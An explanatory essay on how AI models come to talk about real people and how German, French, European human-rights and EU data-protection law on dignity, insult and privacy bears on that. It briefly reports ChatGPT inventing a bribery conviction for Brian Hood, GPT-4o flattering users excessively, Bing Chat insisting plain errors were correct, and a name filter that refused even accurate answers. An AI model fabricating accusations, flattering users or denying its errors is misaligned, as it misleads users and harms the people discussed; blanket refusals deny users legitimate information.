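# Whose law on dignity and speech should decide how AI models talk about people

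## How a model comes to have a default about people

AI models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about real people: heads of government, local officials, job applicants, neighbors. The law on what may be said about a person differs between countries. Continental Europe has a dignity-based tradition, in which the law protects a person's honor, image and private life as part of human dignity, and courts balance speech against them. The United States has a speech-protective tradition, in which the constitution strongly protects speech about people, with narrow exceptions. Companies offer the same models on both sides of the Atlantic, so someone has to decide how a model talks about people where the two traditions conflict, and the companies make much of that decision before any court hears a case.

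Brian Hood, an Australian mayor in 2023, had earlier been the whistleblower in a bribery affair. A model asked who he is can tell the whole story, give only part of it (for example, his office but not the bribery affair), hedge, or refuse to answer. In 2023 OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, answered falsely that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, and he threatened to sue, as TechSpot recounts. By December 2024 ChatGPT was refusing, breaking off with an error message when his name came up.

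Whatever a company does, its model will respond in some way when a user types in a name, and users draw conclusions even from a refusal. ChatGPT also broke off at the name "David Mayer", and 404 Media found five separate threads about that name on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

### Where the behavior comes from

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, until it produces words that are likely to follow the words before them. What the model says about a person depends partly on what that writing contains about them, and how much. ChatGPT probably attributed a bribery crime to Hood, who had exposed it, because his name appeared in reports of the case. Training produces one set of numerical weights, and users in Berlin and Boston get answers from the same weights. A company could train separate models for separate markets, but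 that would be an expensive way to change what a model says about people.

Developers then train the model further to follow a written description of how it should behave, called a model specification. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers in many countries now publish these documents, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one. During training, Anthropic's model criticizes and revises its own answers using the constitution's principles, according to Fortune (2026). The company also uses the constitution to generate artificial training examples, The Decoder reports.

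No specification can list every question about every person, so much depends on how a model applies general guidance to the cases it leaves out. Anthropic mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh, along with a short list of things Claude should never do. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. It revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* it also asks for good judgment where its instructions don't cover a case. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged that the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character had, if anything, widened.

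A model's behavior can differ from what its company has written. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. The company usually writes the document to run up to three months ahead of its models, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behavior by accident, and it cannot cover every unusual situation that arises among hundreds of millions of users. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. *SpecEval* (2025) points to an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, against the company's own specification. With the October 2026 revision, OpenAI still acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A sentence in a specification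 about how to treat people is therefore good evidence of what the company intends but weaker evidence of what a user will see.

Next come system instructions, text that the company, or a developer building on its model, places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. They can change a model's manner a great deal. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, recalls the early days of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose instructions stressed secrecy and protection of the brand. The chatbot became defensive when users challenged it and insisted that plain errors were correct. System instructions are an easy way to make a model behave differently by country, because a company can add a paragraph for users in France without retraining anything. It can also vary them by user, and OpenAI (2025) gives a user's age as one reason to do so. In many products, users can add standing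 instructions of their own, and a product may also carry over information from their earlier conversations.

Many models can also search the web. The model sends a query, the search program returns text, and the model uses that text to write its answer. The training data may contain only a line or two about a private person, or nothing, so nearly all the model's information about them may come from search. A model can therefore give a detailed account of someone who doesn't appear in its training data. Search results change from week to week, and a search service can return different pages in different countries.

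Last, a company can put a filter between the model and the user, a separate program that checks the output and can stop it. ChatGPT's trouble with names came from a hard-coded filter of this kind, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database preserves. Besides Hood, the names included Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, both law professors. Users could not get around the filter with tricks such as asking ChatGPT to read "David Mayer" backwards. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface got answers as usual. Since a filter can vary by product, it can also vary by country.

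### Defaults, fixed rules and legal duties

A model's default is what it does when neither the application's developer nor the user has told it otherwise. OpenAI describes its own defaults as "overridable starting points". Most people never change them, so the model follows them for most questions about most people.

A fixed rule can look the same as a default until someone asks for something else. OpenAI, for example, has a standing policy against abuse but says a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, which makes the model's politeness a default. The company's rule against giving out private information about people is fixed, and it holds whatever the user or developer says. Some defaults are easier to change than others. OpenAI lets context alone shift some of them, such as tone, while others, such as truthfulness, change only on an explicit instruction. The October 2026 revision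 kept this arrangement. According to Constantin, most of the rules in it remain defaults. Mowshowitz found that the order of authority is essentially unchanged and that the revision puts more stress on the exposure of private personal information as a reason for having fixed rules.

A state imposes a legal duty, which binds the company, or perhaps the user who repeats what the model wrote. The company can rewrite its own fixed rules but not a statute. A statute affects what a model writes only once someone at the company implements it through training, an instruction or a filter, and they may do so badly or too broadly.

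The law forbids certain statements about people, but it hardly ever requires a company to have its model answer a stranger's question about a third person. A company may therefore be stricter than any country requires, as the block on names was. Hood complained about a false story about a crime, but the filter stopped every answer that contained his name, including accurate answers crediting him with exposing a bribery affair.

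Some of this strictness is self-protection. OpenAI lists avoiding legal and reputational harm to itself among the aims of the Model Spec. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but a cautious default has drawbacks that usually fall on people outside the company, and so does a permissive one. Who should bear them is partly an ethical question. Better models will not settle it because, as OpenAI itself argues, intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another.

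### Who has a stake in the answer

The user wants an answer, often for a good reason, such as checking a landlord, preparing for a meeting or deciding how to vote. The person discussed, meaning the real individual the question or answer is about, is usually not the user and has not agreed to be discussed. The public also has a stake, because it needs to know what powerful people do and is better off when the information in circulation is true.

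These interests do not always conflict. When ChatGPT falsely called Hood a criminal, it served nobody, because it misinformed the user, damaged Hood's reputation, and misled voters about a mayor. The filter that followed is harder to judge. It kept ChatGPT from repeating the claim, but it also kept Hood's real record from anyone who asked. A filter that matches a string of letters also affects everyone else with the same name. 404 Media could not establish which David Mayer the block on that name was for.

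The person discussed has the least influence over how a model talks about people. A user who dislikes a model's manners can change the settings or go to a competitor. OpenAI relies on that kind of pressure when it gives developers wide latitude, because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. Someone who is only the subject of other people's questions can't apply that pressure. Frazier makes a related point about Anthropic's constitution, which its designers wrote on their own authority, without the consent of the people the model's actions may affect. Similarly, where OpenAI's 2025 text explains that the applicable law may depend on jurisdiction, it gives the locations of the developer and the user as examples but does not mention where the person discussed lives.

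What the person discussed does have is the law, which offers several different kinds of claim:

- Defamation is a false statement of fact to a third party that harms someone's reputation. Truth is normally a defense, though countries differ on who has to prove it.
- Privacy law can restrict even true statements, if they expose matters such as a person's health, home or family life.
- Insult is an expression of contempt, and it need not assert any fact at all. Some countries, Germany among them, treat it as a crime.
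- Data protection governs any handling of information about an identifiable person, whether or not it harms that person's reputation. In the European Union the chief instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR.

### Five test questions

General statements about dignity and free speech are easy to agree with and hard to apply. Five requests make the disagreement concrete.

1. A false accusation. A user asks what a named, real person is known for, and the model invents a crime that the person did not commit.
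2. An old conviction. A user asks about a named private person, and the true answer includes a crime for which a court convicted that person twenty years ago.
3. A politician's illness. A user asks whether a named politician in office is seriously ill, and with what.
4. An insulting poem. A user asks for a crude poem that ridicules a named politician.
5. A compiled profile. A user asks for everything there is to find about a named private person, and the model assembles a profile from scattered public pages: an employer here, a street there, a running club's results, a photograph of a child's school.

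Hood's case, a false accusation, is in one respect the easiest of the five, because no one has an interest in the invented crime. The dispute is over who should answer for it and what they must do to put it right. In the other four, the user is asking for the very thing the person discussed may object to. The conviction happened. The illness may also be real, and voters may have a reason to know about it. The poem may make no factual claim that anyone could check. The pages used in the profile were already public, and the objection is to putting them together.

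The requests also depend on different parts of the system, so a remedy that works for one may not help with another. Invented crimes typically come from training, and a company that finds them hard to train away may add a filter, as OpenAI did. The profile depends mostly on web search. Whether the model writes the poem depends largely on whether the company has made politeness a default or a fixed rule.

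Companies, or the lawmakers who bind them, could settle such questions in three ways. They could give a model one worldwide default, which could favor dignity, speech or a balance of the two. They could vary the model's behavior by country, based on where the user is or where the person discussed lives. Or they could let either the user or the person discussed choose through settings.

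## Dignity and honor in continental European law

The dignity-based tradition gives people some control over how others see them. James Whitman, a comparative lawyer at Yale, gave the best-known account of its origins in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004). He argued that Americans and continental Europeans care equally about privacy but fear different intruders. Americans mostly fear the state, especially when it intrudes on the home. The French and Germans mostly fear the press and anyone else who gathers and spreads information that could humiliate a person. French and German law therefore protects people's image, name and reputation, and gives them a say in what others disclose about them. Whitman treats these protections as a single right to control one's public image.

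### How a privilege of rank became a general right

Whitman's history begins in the aristocratic societies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where a nobleman could expect a court to punish an insult to his honor but a laborer could not. Over two centuries, France and Germany extended this privilege to everyone instead of abolishing it, a process Whitman calls "leveling up". His starkest example is execution, since well-born offenders once had the privilege of being beheaded while others were hanged, and the guillotine extended beheading to everyone. Insult law expanded in a similar way, from protecting the honor of the classes that fought duels in the nineteenth century to protecting everyone's honor today.

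In France, privacy law developed alongside the free press. The constitution of 1791 protected the press but made insults about private life punishable. When France relaxed censorship in 1819, the liberal politician Pierre-Paul Royer-Collard argued that private life must be "walled off" even from true reports. For some decades Frenchmen defended private life mainly by dueling. In 1833 royalists and republicans fought more than one duel over the news that the Duchess of Berry, a widow and a prisoner, was pregnant.

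In 1867 the Paris appeals court ruled on photographs of Alexandre Dumas, the author of *The Three Musketeers*, with his lover, the actress Adah Isaacs Menken. Dumas had posed for them and admitted in court that he had sold the rights, but he sued when the photographer sold them widely. The court held that a person who had agreed to such a publication could still withdraw consent, because seeing the pictures in print might make him realize that he had forgotten his dignity. It ordered the photographer to sell the rights to Dumas. On this reasoning, nobody can permanently sell their dignity, and people keep some say over material about them that is already public. Users who ask an AI model to compile a profile of someone may assume that the person has no such say.

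German law developed more through scholarship. From the 1880s, jurists combined the Roman law of insult with artists' rights over their work to build a law of "personality". A scandal over photographs of Bismarck on his deathbed led to a statute on images in 1907.

Many Europeans see dignity law as a reaction to Nazism. Whitman replies that the standard commentary on the German Civil Code was already arguing for a general personality right in the early 1940s, on behalf of every "Volk-comrade". The regime promised honor to ordinary Germans while denying it to those it persecuted. This is good evidence that the vocabulary is older than the postwar constitution, but weaker evidence that the right itself is, because a claim that depends on race and service to the community differs from one that every person holds. Whitman himself says the protection has flourished especially since the 1950s,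 and in 1957 the same commentary complained that the new doctrine went too far, which suggests that the doctrine had not simply carried over. Stefan Gottwald, a historian whom Whitman cites, explains the 1950s doctrine as an attempt to protect former Nazis.

Dignity also has sources other than rank. Samuel Moyn stresses its debt to a Christian conception of democracy, and Christopher McCrudden traces it back to Rome, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron also gives a leveling-up account, and McJunkin (2015), in *Rank Among Equals*, objects that extending old privileges in the name of equality can entrench the social norms that came with them. If the law protects respectability as the upper classes once defined it, it may do less for people those classes never considered respectable.

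A company can choose a default without settling the historical question, but Whitman's point about intuitions is harder to ignore. He argues that legal and social traditions shape people's sense of what is private, so neither side can prove its case by observing that a disclosure feels horrible.

### The German personality right

Under Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, human dignity is inviolable, and the state must respect and protect it. Article 2 gives everyone the right to develop their personality freely, within the rights of others, the constitutional order and the moral law. The Basic Law has no article on reputation or photographs, but in 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, drew on Articles 1 and 2 to recognize a general personality right that people can enforce against one another. A lawyer for Hjalmar Schacht, Hitler's former economics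 minister, had sent a newspaper a formal demand for a correction. The newspaper cut the text and printed it among the readers' letters. The lawyer won because the edited version gave the public a false picture of him.

German law deliberately leaves the scope of the personality right open, and a judge finds a violation only after weighing the interests on both sides. By contrast, if someone damages another person's body or property, the law presumes that the act was unlawful unless they can justify it. Courts have used the openness of the personality right to protect people's images, their private lives and their own words. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an interview she had never given. On that reasoning, a quotation that a model invents could infringe the right even if it didn't harm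 the person's reputation.

Article 5 provides the counterweight by protecting the expression of opinions, within limits set by general laws, the protection of young people and the right to personal honor. The Constitutional Court's *Lüth* judgment of 1958 established how much weight Article 5 carries in private disputes. Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor obtained an injunction against Lüth under the Civil Code, but the Constitutional Court lifted it. The judges reasoned that basic rights chiefly protect people from the state but also express values that courts must apply when they interpret private law. They added that courts must read laws that restrict speech in light of how much a democracy needs free speech. German courts therefore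 weigh constitutional rights even when a private person sues a company.

*Mephisto*, decided in 1971, shows how uncertain the weighing can be. Klaus Mann's novel follows an actor who accommodates the Nazis to advance his career, and readers recognized Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who had died in 1963. Gründgens's adopted son obtained a ban on the book. Article 5 guarantees artistic freedom without the limits it sets on opinion, but the Constitutional Court held that human dignity could still restrict it, even after a person's death, though this protection weakens as memory of the person fades. The judges split three to three on whether the ban was justified, so it stood. One dissenter objected that the lower courts had read a novel as if it were a report on Gründgens's life. A developer will struggle to reduce a test that divided constitutional judges evenly to an instruction for a model.

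### Fact and opinion

German cases often depend on whether a statement is one of fact or of opinion, because the law protects the two to very different degrees. Evidence can show whether a statement of fact such as "she took a bribe" is true or false, while an opinion such as "she is a disgrace to her office" expresses the speaker's position.

Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law does not protect statements that the speaker knows are false or that have already been proven false. Under section 186 of the Criminal Code, a person who spreads a damaging factual claim about someone else commits an offense unless the claim can be proven true, so the speaker bears the risk when nobody can establish the truth. Judges apply this rule less strictly to people who researched a matter of public concern with proper care. True statements are usually lawful even when they hurt, but they receive less protection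 the further they reach into private life.

The law protects opinions even if they are unreasonable or harsh, but judges can still rule against the speaker after weighing free speech against the other person's honor. They skip this balancing only in a few narrow categories, chiefly attacks on human dignity itself and "abusive criticism", in which the speaker is no longer arguing about an issue and only wants to degrade the person.

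Before punishing a speaker, German courts must rule out the harmless readings of an ambiguous statement. In 1995 the Constitutional Court overturned convictions of people who had said or written that soldiers are murderers, because the lower courts had read the words as accusing particular soldiers of a crime without properly ruling out a general condemnation of killing in war. When a claimant only wants to stop a statement in future, however, the court's 2005 *Stolpe* decision allows judges to rely on the damaging reading, since the speaker can make the meaning clear next time. An order about what a model may write in future looks more like a *Stolpe* case, which favors the person discussed.

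The invented prison term for Brian Hood is a claim of fact that records can disprove, so Article 5 would not protect it. In a case about Google, a Munich court has taken up the separate question of who is responsible for a sentence that a model wrote.

### Insult and the protection of politicians

Section 185 of the German Criminal Code punishes insult with up to one year in prison, or two if the insult is public. Section 188 raises the maximum to three years when a public insult is aimed at someone in political life, down to the local level, relates to their position, and is likely to make their public work considerably harder. Most prosecutions have ended in fines, according to DW's *Germany could scrap law banning insults against politicians* (2026). Section 188 dates from 1951 and has roots in a 1931 decree by President Hindenburg, according to Brandner, Fetsch and colleagues' *Entwurf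 eines Gesetzes zur Abschaffung des § 188 des Strafgesetzbuches* (2026), a bill from the far-right party AfD to abolish the section. It covered only defamation until 2021, when parliament added insult as part of a law against right-wing extremism and hate crime and let prosecutors act without a complaint from the politician. DW links the change partly to the murder of the conservative politician Walter Lübcke in 2019.

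The results have embarrassed some of the people the law protects. In 2024 police searched the home of a 64-year-old pensioner who had called the economy minister, Robert Habeck, an idiot, although he had also used banned far-right symbols. In 2026 a Facebook user had to pay €2,000 for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz", or lying Fritz, but prosecutors decided that "Pinocchio", which makes much the same accusation, was free speech. Police counted 4,792 investigations in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024 and almost 85 percent more than in 2023, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany sees record number of criminal insults against politicians* (2026). These figures don't include convictions, and some of the rise may come from more reporting of insults.

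Opponents want politicians to rely on the ordinary insult law like everyone else. The liberal FDP (2025) argues that fear of consequences leads people to censor themselves. Defenders, mainly the Social Democrats, point to about 200,000 unpaid local politicians and the difficulty of finding candidates. In a Forsa poll in early June 2026, 58 percent of Germans favored keeping the section and 38 percent favored scrapping it.

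Parliament voted down one AfD bill in January 2026, and the party introduced another in June. By then almost every party wanted to abolish section 188, but the Social Democrats were blocking abolition, according to MOZ's *Beleidigung von Politikern*. That month the federal and state justice ministers agreed on a compromise that would limit the section to local politicians. Their resolution, the Justizministerkonferenz's *Reform des strafrechtlichen Ehrschutzes für Personen des politischen Lebens* (2026), reaffirms the original aim of shielding local officials from abuse, but the decision lies with parliament. In August several parties were still contesting the law, as Gonçalves reported in *Alemanha quer mudar lei que protege políticos de insultos* (2026). A developer who wrote section 188 into a model's fixed rules today might soon be enforcing a law that Germany had narrowed or dropped.

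### Private life and the European Court of Human Rights

France put its case law on private life into a statute in 1970. Article 9 of the Civil Code gives everyone the right to respect for their private life, and in urgent cases a judge can order a seizure or other measures before a full trial. A claimant who proves the intrusion can get damages without proving further harm. Defamation and insult fall under a separate press law of 1881.

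The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg sits above the national courts and hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It has to reconcile Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private life, with Article 10, on freedom of expression, and the two articles have equal rank.

In *Von Hannover* (2004), Princess Caroline of Monaco complained about magazine photographs of her shopping, riding and on holiday. German courts had allowed many of them because they considered her a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", who had to accept photographs almost anywhere except in a secluded place. The European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated her right to private life. It gave the most weight to whether a publication contributed to a debate of general interest. Princess Caroline held no public office, and the court found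 that the pictures served only to satisfy readers' curiosity.

German courts then changed their approach, and the Court reviewed the result in a second *Von Hannover* judgment in February 2012. On the same day it decided *Axel Springer*. The tabloid *Bild* had reported the arrest of a television actor for cocaine possession at the Munich beer festival, and German courts had forbidden most of the coverage. The Court ruled for the publisher by twelve votes to five. The actor was well known for playing a police superintendent, he had talked to the press about his private life, and prosecutors had confirmed the facts. The judgment sets out what a court should weigh:

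- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person behaved toward the media beforehand
- how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severe the penalty is

The circumstances in which a photograph was taken also count. If national judges have weighed these factors properly, the Court needs strong reasons to overrule them, so two countries can reach different results and both comply with the Convention.

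The European Court of Human Rights expects politicians to tolerate more criticism than anyone else. In *Lingens* (1986), it held that Austria could not punish a journalist for accusing the chancellor of "the basest opportunism", partly because nobody can prove a value judgment. But fame does not justify every publication. Politicians still have a right to a private life, and a person unknown to the public can claim more protection than one who has sought attention.

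The judges wrote these criteria for publishers, who know what story they are telling. A model often has no information about why a user is asking, and its answer may reach only one reader. A small audience reduces the consequences of an answer, but it also makes it harder to show that the answer contributes to public debate.

### A politician's illness

The European Court of Human Rights' closest case on an office-holder's illness is *Plon* (2004). President François Mitterrand learned that he had cancer soon after his election in 1981, and for years the public received misleading bulletins about his health. His doctor described this in a book published in January 1996, nine days after Mitterrand's death. French courts stopped its sale at once and made the ban permanent in October. The Court accepted the first ban, which came while the family's grief was fresh, but not the second. By then,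 the public's interest in the history of the presidency outweighed the need to protect confidential medical details that many people had already read.

Mitterrand was dead, so the case is only a partial guide to cases about living politicians. The second *Von Hannover* judgment helps a little. One of the photographs showed Caroline on a skiing holiday and accompanied an article about the illness of her father, Prince Rainier, then the reigning prince. The Court accepted that his illness, and how his family behaved during it, could be a matter of general interest.

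A model asked whether a serving politician is seriously ill could usually repeat what the politician has disclosed. It could also fairly safely repeat reliable reports that an illness affects the politician's ability to do the job. Sharing details of treatment that have no bearing on the office would be much harder to justify. Guessing a diagnosis from photographs or rumor would be harder still, because it makes a factual claim without evidence. European data protection law places further restrictions on information about health.

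### An insulting poem

On March 31, 2016, the satirist Jan Böhmermann read a poem about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, on German public television. He presented it as an example of what the law does not allow. The poem mixed crude sexual insults with lines about Erdoğan's treatment of minorities.

Prosecutors in Mainz dropped Erdoğan's criminal case against Böhmermann in October 2016 because they could not prove that Böhmermann had meant the exaggerations as a serious insult. The German government had authorized the investigation under section 103, which covered insults to foreign heads of state. Parliament repealed that section in 2018 after the debate over the poem, as Brandner and Renner recall in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Meinungsfreiheit* (2025), an earlier AfD bill.

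Erdoğan mostly won in the civil courts. In 2017 the Hamburg Regional Court banned Böhmermann from repeating 18 of the poem's 24 lines, mainly the sexual ones. The Hamburg appeals court upheld the ban in 2018. In 2019 the Federal Court of Justice refused to allow a further appeal, and in 2022 the Constitutional Court declined to hear Böhmermann's complaint.

On this evidence, a model can write a crude poem that ridicules a politician's record and stay well within German law. The legal risk comes from sexual humiliation unrelated to anything the politician did. Böhmermann could invoke artistic freedom and had framed his poem with an explanation, but the Hamburg court still banned three quarters of its lines. A user who asks for abuse without such a frame has a weaker case, though a poem that only one person sees does far less harm than a broadcast. The court's line-by-line approach also suggests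 that a model could write the poem without the sexual abuse instead of refusing the whole request.

### Whether honor law serves the powerful

Many of the leading cases involve royalty and celebrities. Whitman imagines an American cynic who concludes that continental privacy law gives everyone an equal right to be safe from paparazzi. This objection is more serious in politics. Powerful people have the most to hide and the most money for lawyers, and a law that makes the speaker prove the truth helps them silence critics. When the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was murdered in 2017, she was facing more than forty libel suits. Section 188 goes further and gives politicians special protection under criminal law.

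Whitman answers that the law has long protected ordinary people as well as princesses. It limits what lenders can learn about their customers and what employers can read in their workers' email, and it protects the dignity of prisoners. This answer supports privacy law in general more than it supports the criminal law of insult.

The Constitutional Court gave a different answer in the case of Renate Künast, a Green politician who wanted to find out who had posted obscene comments about her on Facebook. In 2019 a Berlin court found that none of the 22 comments was a punishable insult. She won on twelve of them in later rounds, and in December 2021 the Constitutional Court overturned the refusal on the other ten. The Berlin judges had treated words as an insult only if they amounted to abusive criticism, so they had skipped the balancing that the constitution requires. The Constitutional Court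 added that protecting politicians also serves the public, because people are unlikely to take part in public life if they have to endure unlimited abuse. That is a good argument for protecting a village mayor, but Isaak Schumann, a lawyer who spoke to DW, found that section 188 mostly served top politicians.

A European Union directive of April 2024 addresses abusive lawsuits. It requires that courts be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims against public participation early, order the claimant to provide security for costs, and impose penalties. Member states had until May 7, 2026, to adopt it into national law. The directive would not have helped the man who called Merz a "lying Fritz", because it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element.

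The objection is therefore strongest against special criminal protection for politicians, and much weaker against a remedy for false claims, which a private person may need more than a minister does. A model that refused every insult to a politician would refuse even to call Merz "Pinocchio", a name over which German prosecutors declined to bring charges.

### Where European countries differ

European law on people's dignity is a set of differing national laws. Romania's criminal code, in force since 2014, does not make insult or defamation a crime. France abolished its special offense of insulting the president in 2013. Its press law now punishes a public insult to the president with a fine, whereas section 188 of Germany's criminal code allows up to three years in prison.

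German and French law also differ on the rights of the dead. In Germany, *Mephisto* gave Gründgens some protection after death. In the litigation over the Mitterrand book, France's highest civil court held that the right to sue over one's private life ends at death, so the book's opponents had to rely on medical secrecy.

Continental European countries differ even on whether a person's income is private. Whitman describes a traditional French rule, somewhat weaker in recent years, under which revealing another person's salary was in itself a violation of privacy. In Finland, anyone can ask the tax office for a neighbor's taxable income.

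## Control over personal data and the right to be forgotten

Although anyone can ask the Finnish tax office about a neighbor's income, Finland stopped two companies from publishing the same figures in bulk. In 2002 the magazine *Veropörssi* printed the names and taxable incomes of 1.2 million people. Its publisher and an associated company then offered a service that let people text a name and receive that person's income. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the Finnish ban by fifteen votes to two. The authorities objected to the scale of the copying and distribution, even though the figures were true and open to the public and publishing them insulted nobody.

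The companies had run into data protection law, which is younger than the law of honor. The German state of Hesse passed the first general data protection statute in 1970, the Yale legal scholar Robert Post notes in *Data Privacy and Dignitary Privacy* (2018). France's act of 1978 let people demand the erasure of "expired" data. In 1983 the German Constitutional Court, reviewing a national census, derived a right of "informational self-determination" from the general personality right. The GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018.

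### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not be secret, embarrassing or important. In 2003 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest court on EU law, applied the GDPR's predecessor to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page. She mentioned telephone numbers and hobbies, and wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time, which the Court treated as health data.

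A judge in a defamation case asks whether a statement is false and damaging, whereas a data protection authority asks whether the company had a good enough reason to handle the information at all. Correctly telling a stranger which running club someone belongs to does not harm that person's honor, but the company still needs such a reason. AI developers mostly rely on their "legitimate interests", which count only if the interests of the people concerned do not override them. Data protection law can apply when a company collects training text, when its model searches the web and when the model writes an answer.

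Six articles bear most directly on statements about people:

- Article 5 requires accuracy. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering what it uses the data for. It must also limit itself to the data it needs.
- Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- Article 17 gives them a right to erasure, for instance when a company no longer needs the data or handled them unlawfully. The right gives way where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information.
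- Article 9 prohibits handling data about health, sex life, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and some other matters, with listed exceptions. One covers information that the person has manifestly made public.
- Article 10 reserves data about criminal convictions and offenses for official authorities and for uses that EU or national law authorizes with safeguards.
- Article 85 tells member states to reconcile data protection with free expression, and to make the exemptions that journalism, scholarship, art and literature need.

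Article 9 of the GDPR makes an exception for information that people make public themselves. This applies to an illness that a politician has announced, but not to a diagnosis guessed from photographs. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the article also protects sensitive facts that emerge only by inference.

### Google Spain and its critics

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed an official notice that property belonging to Mario Costeja González would be auctioned to recover social security debts. The newspaper later digitized its archive, and by 2010 a Google search for his name brought up the notice prominently. Costeja complained to the Spanish data protection authority that the matter had been settled for years. The authority let the newspaper keep the page but ruled against Google.

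In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google was itself responsible for the personal data in its results. It had to remove links from searches for a person's name if the information was, or had become, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. This applied even if the information was true and lawfully published, and the person did not have to show that it harmed them. As a general rule, the person's rights outweighed both Google's business interest and the public's interest in finding the page through their name, though the balance could change for someone with a role in public life. By September 2017, Google had handled more than 700,000 requests covering about 1.9 million web addresses, and had removed links to at least 43 percent of those addresses.

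Post argues that the Court confused two rights. The first, which he calls data privacy, gives people control over information about them, whether or not they have been harmed. It suits organizations that gather data for a fixed purpose, such as judging whether someone can repay a loan, because an official can check whether each item serves that purpose. The second, dignitary privacy, protects people from communications that humiliate or degrade them. Courts decide these claims by weighing the injury against the public's interest in the communication, much as the Strasbourg court does under Article 8 of the Convention.

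Post objects that public discussion has no fixed purpose. The auction notice was published to attract bidders, so one can say when it was no longer needed, but nobody can say when a link has stopped serving "the purposes" of a search engine, which are as open-ended as a library's. He also argues that control is the wrong idea for matters such as Hillary Clinton's emails, which no single person should be able to withdraw from debate. He thinks the Court should have asked only whether the link injured Costeja's dignity, and he criticizes it for leaving enforcement to Google.

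Kohl replies in *The Right to Be Forgotten in Data Protection Law* (2023) by placing data protection squarely within the continental tradition that Whitman described. The GDPR gives extra protection to ethnic origin and political opinions, even though these are often public knowledge, and Kohl connects this with the old concern to shield people, especially minorities, from public humiliation. A fact properly made public for one purpose does not become available to everyone for good, an argument Dumas could have made about his photographs.

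Kohl gives a convincing account of why European law protects information that is already public. She does not resolve Post's practical difficulty, which is worse for a chatbot because it is meant to answer almost anything. But the strength of his argument depends on what the user asks. Letting a minister control answers about their conduct in office would damage democratic debate. When a user asks for everything about a neighbor, though, there is little debate to damage, and the model is doing something close to the organized data gathering for which Post thinks control is suitable.

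### What a search engine must do after a request

*Google Spain* did not settle how search engines must treat information that Articles 9 and 10 restrict. If those prohibitions applied in full, a search engine could hardly index a newspaper. The question reached the Court of Justice in *GC and Others* (2019), after Google and the French authority had rejected four people's requests to remove links. A satirical video linked one of them, a local politician, romantically to a mayor. An article identified another as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The third had been investigated over party funding in a case that ended without a trial, and the fourth had been imprisoned for sexually assaulting children.

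The Court held that the prohibitions bind search engines only within the limits of what they do, which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. Google must then remove a link to sensitive information unless keeping it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. For criminal cases, the Court listed as factors the seriousness of the offense, the outcome, the time that has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, and the consequences of publication. Even if the link to an old report stays, Google must arrange the results so that a user first sees the person's current legal position. The Court left the French judges to decide the four individual cases.

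*TU and RE v Google* (2022) concerned disputed facts. Articles on an American-run website had attacked the investment business of a German couple, and one showed them with luxury cars, a helicopter and a plane. The website's publisher was also accused of running negative stories and then offering to delete them for money. Google said it could not tell whether the articles were true.

The Court held that the couple first had to provide whatever evidence could reasonably be expected of them that a significant part of the content was manifestly inaccurate, but they did not have to sue the publisher first. If the evidence was sufficient, Google had to remove the links. Google did not have to investigate the claims itself, and where the inaccuracy was not obvious, it could wait for a court decision. The Court told search engines to judge thumbnail photographs separately, because a small picture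 without its article can be more intrusive and less informative. In 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice left the articles in the results but ordered Google to remove the thumbnails.

These duties carry over fairly naturally to a model. If it mentions an investigation, it should also mention the acquittal. It should act on good evidence of an error without demanding a court judgment. The ruling on thumbnails is relevant to summaries, since a model that writes "investigated for fraud" also strips a fact of its context. Unlike a search engine, which leads the user to somebody else's page, a model composes the sentence itself, so a court might not allow its developer to wait for a request before applying Articles 9 and 10.

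### Old crimes in press archives

German courts were ruling on publicity about old crimes long before search engines existed. In 1969 two men attacked an army depot at Lebach and killed four soldiers. An accomplice received six years in prison, and shortly before his release the broadcaster ZDF planned a television film that named him and showed his picture. The Constitutional Court stopped the broadcast in 1973. It held that the public's interest in an offender's identity usually prevails when a serious crime is current news but weakens with time, and that a later program must not endanger the person's return to society.

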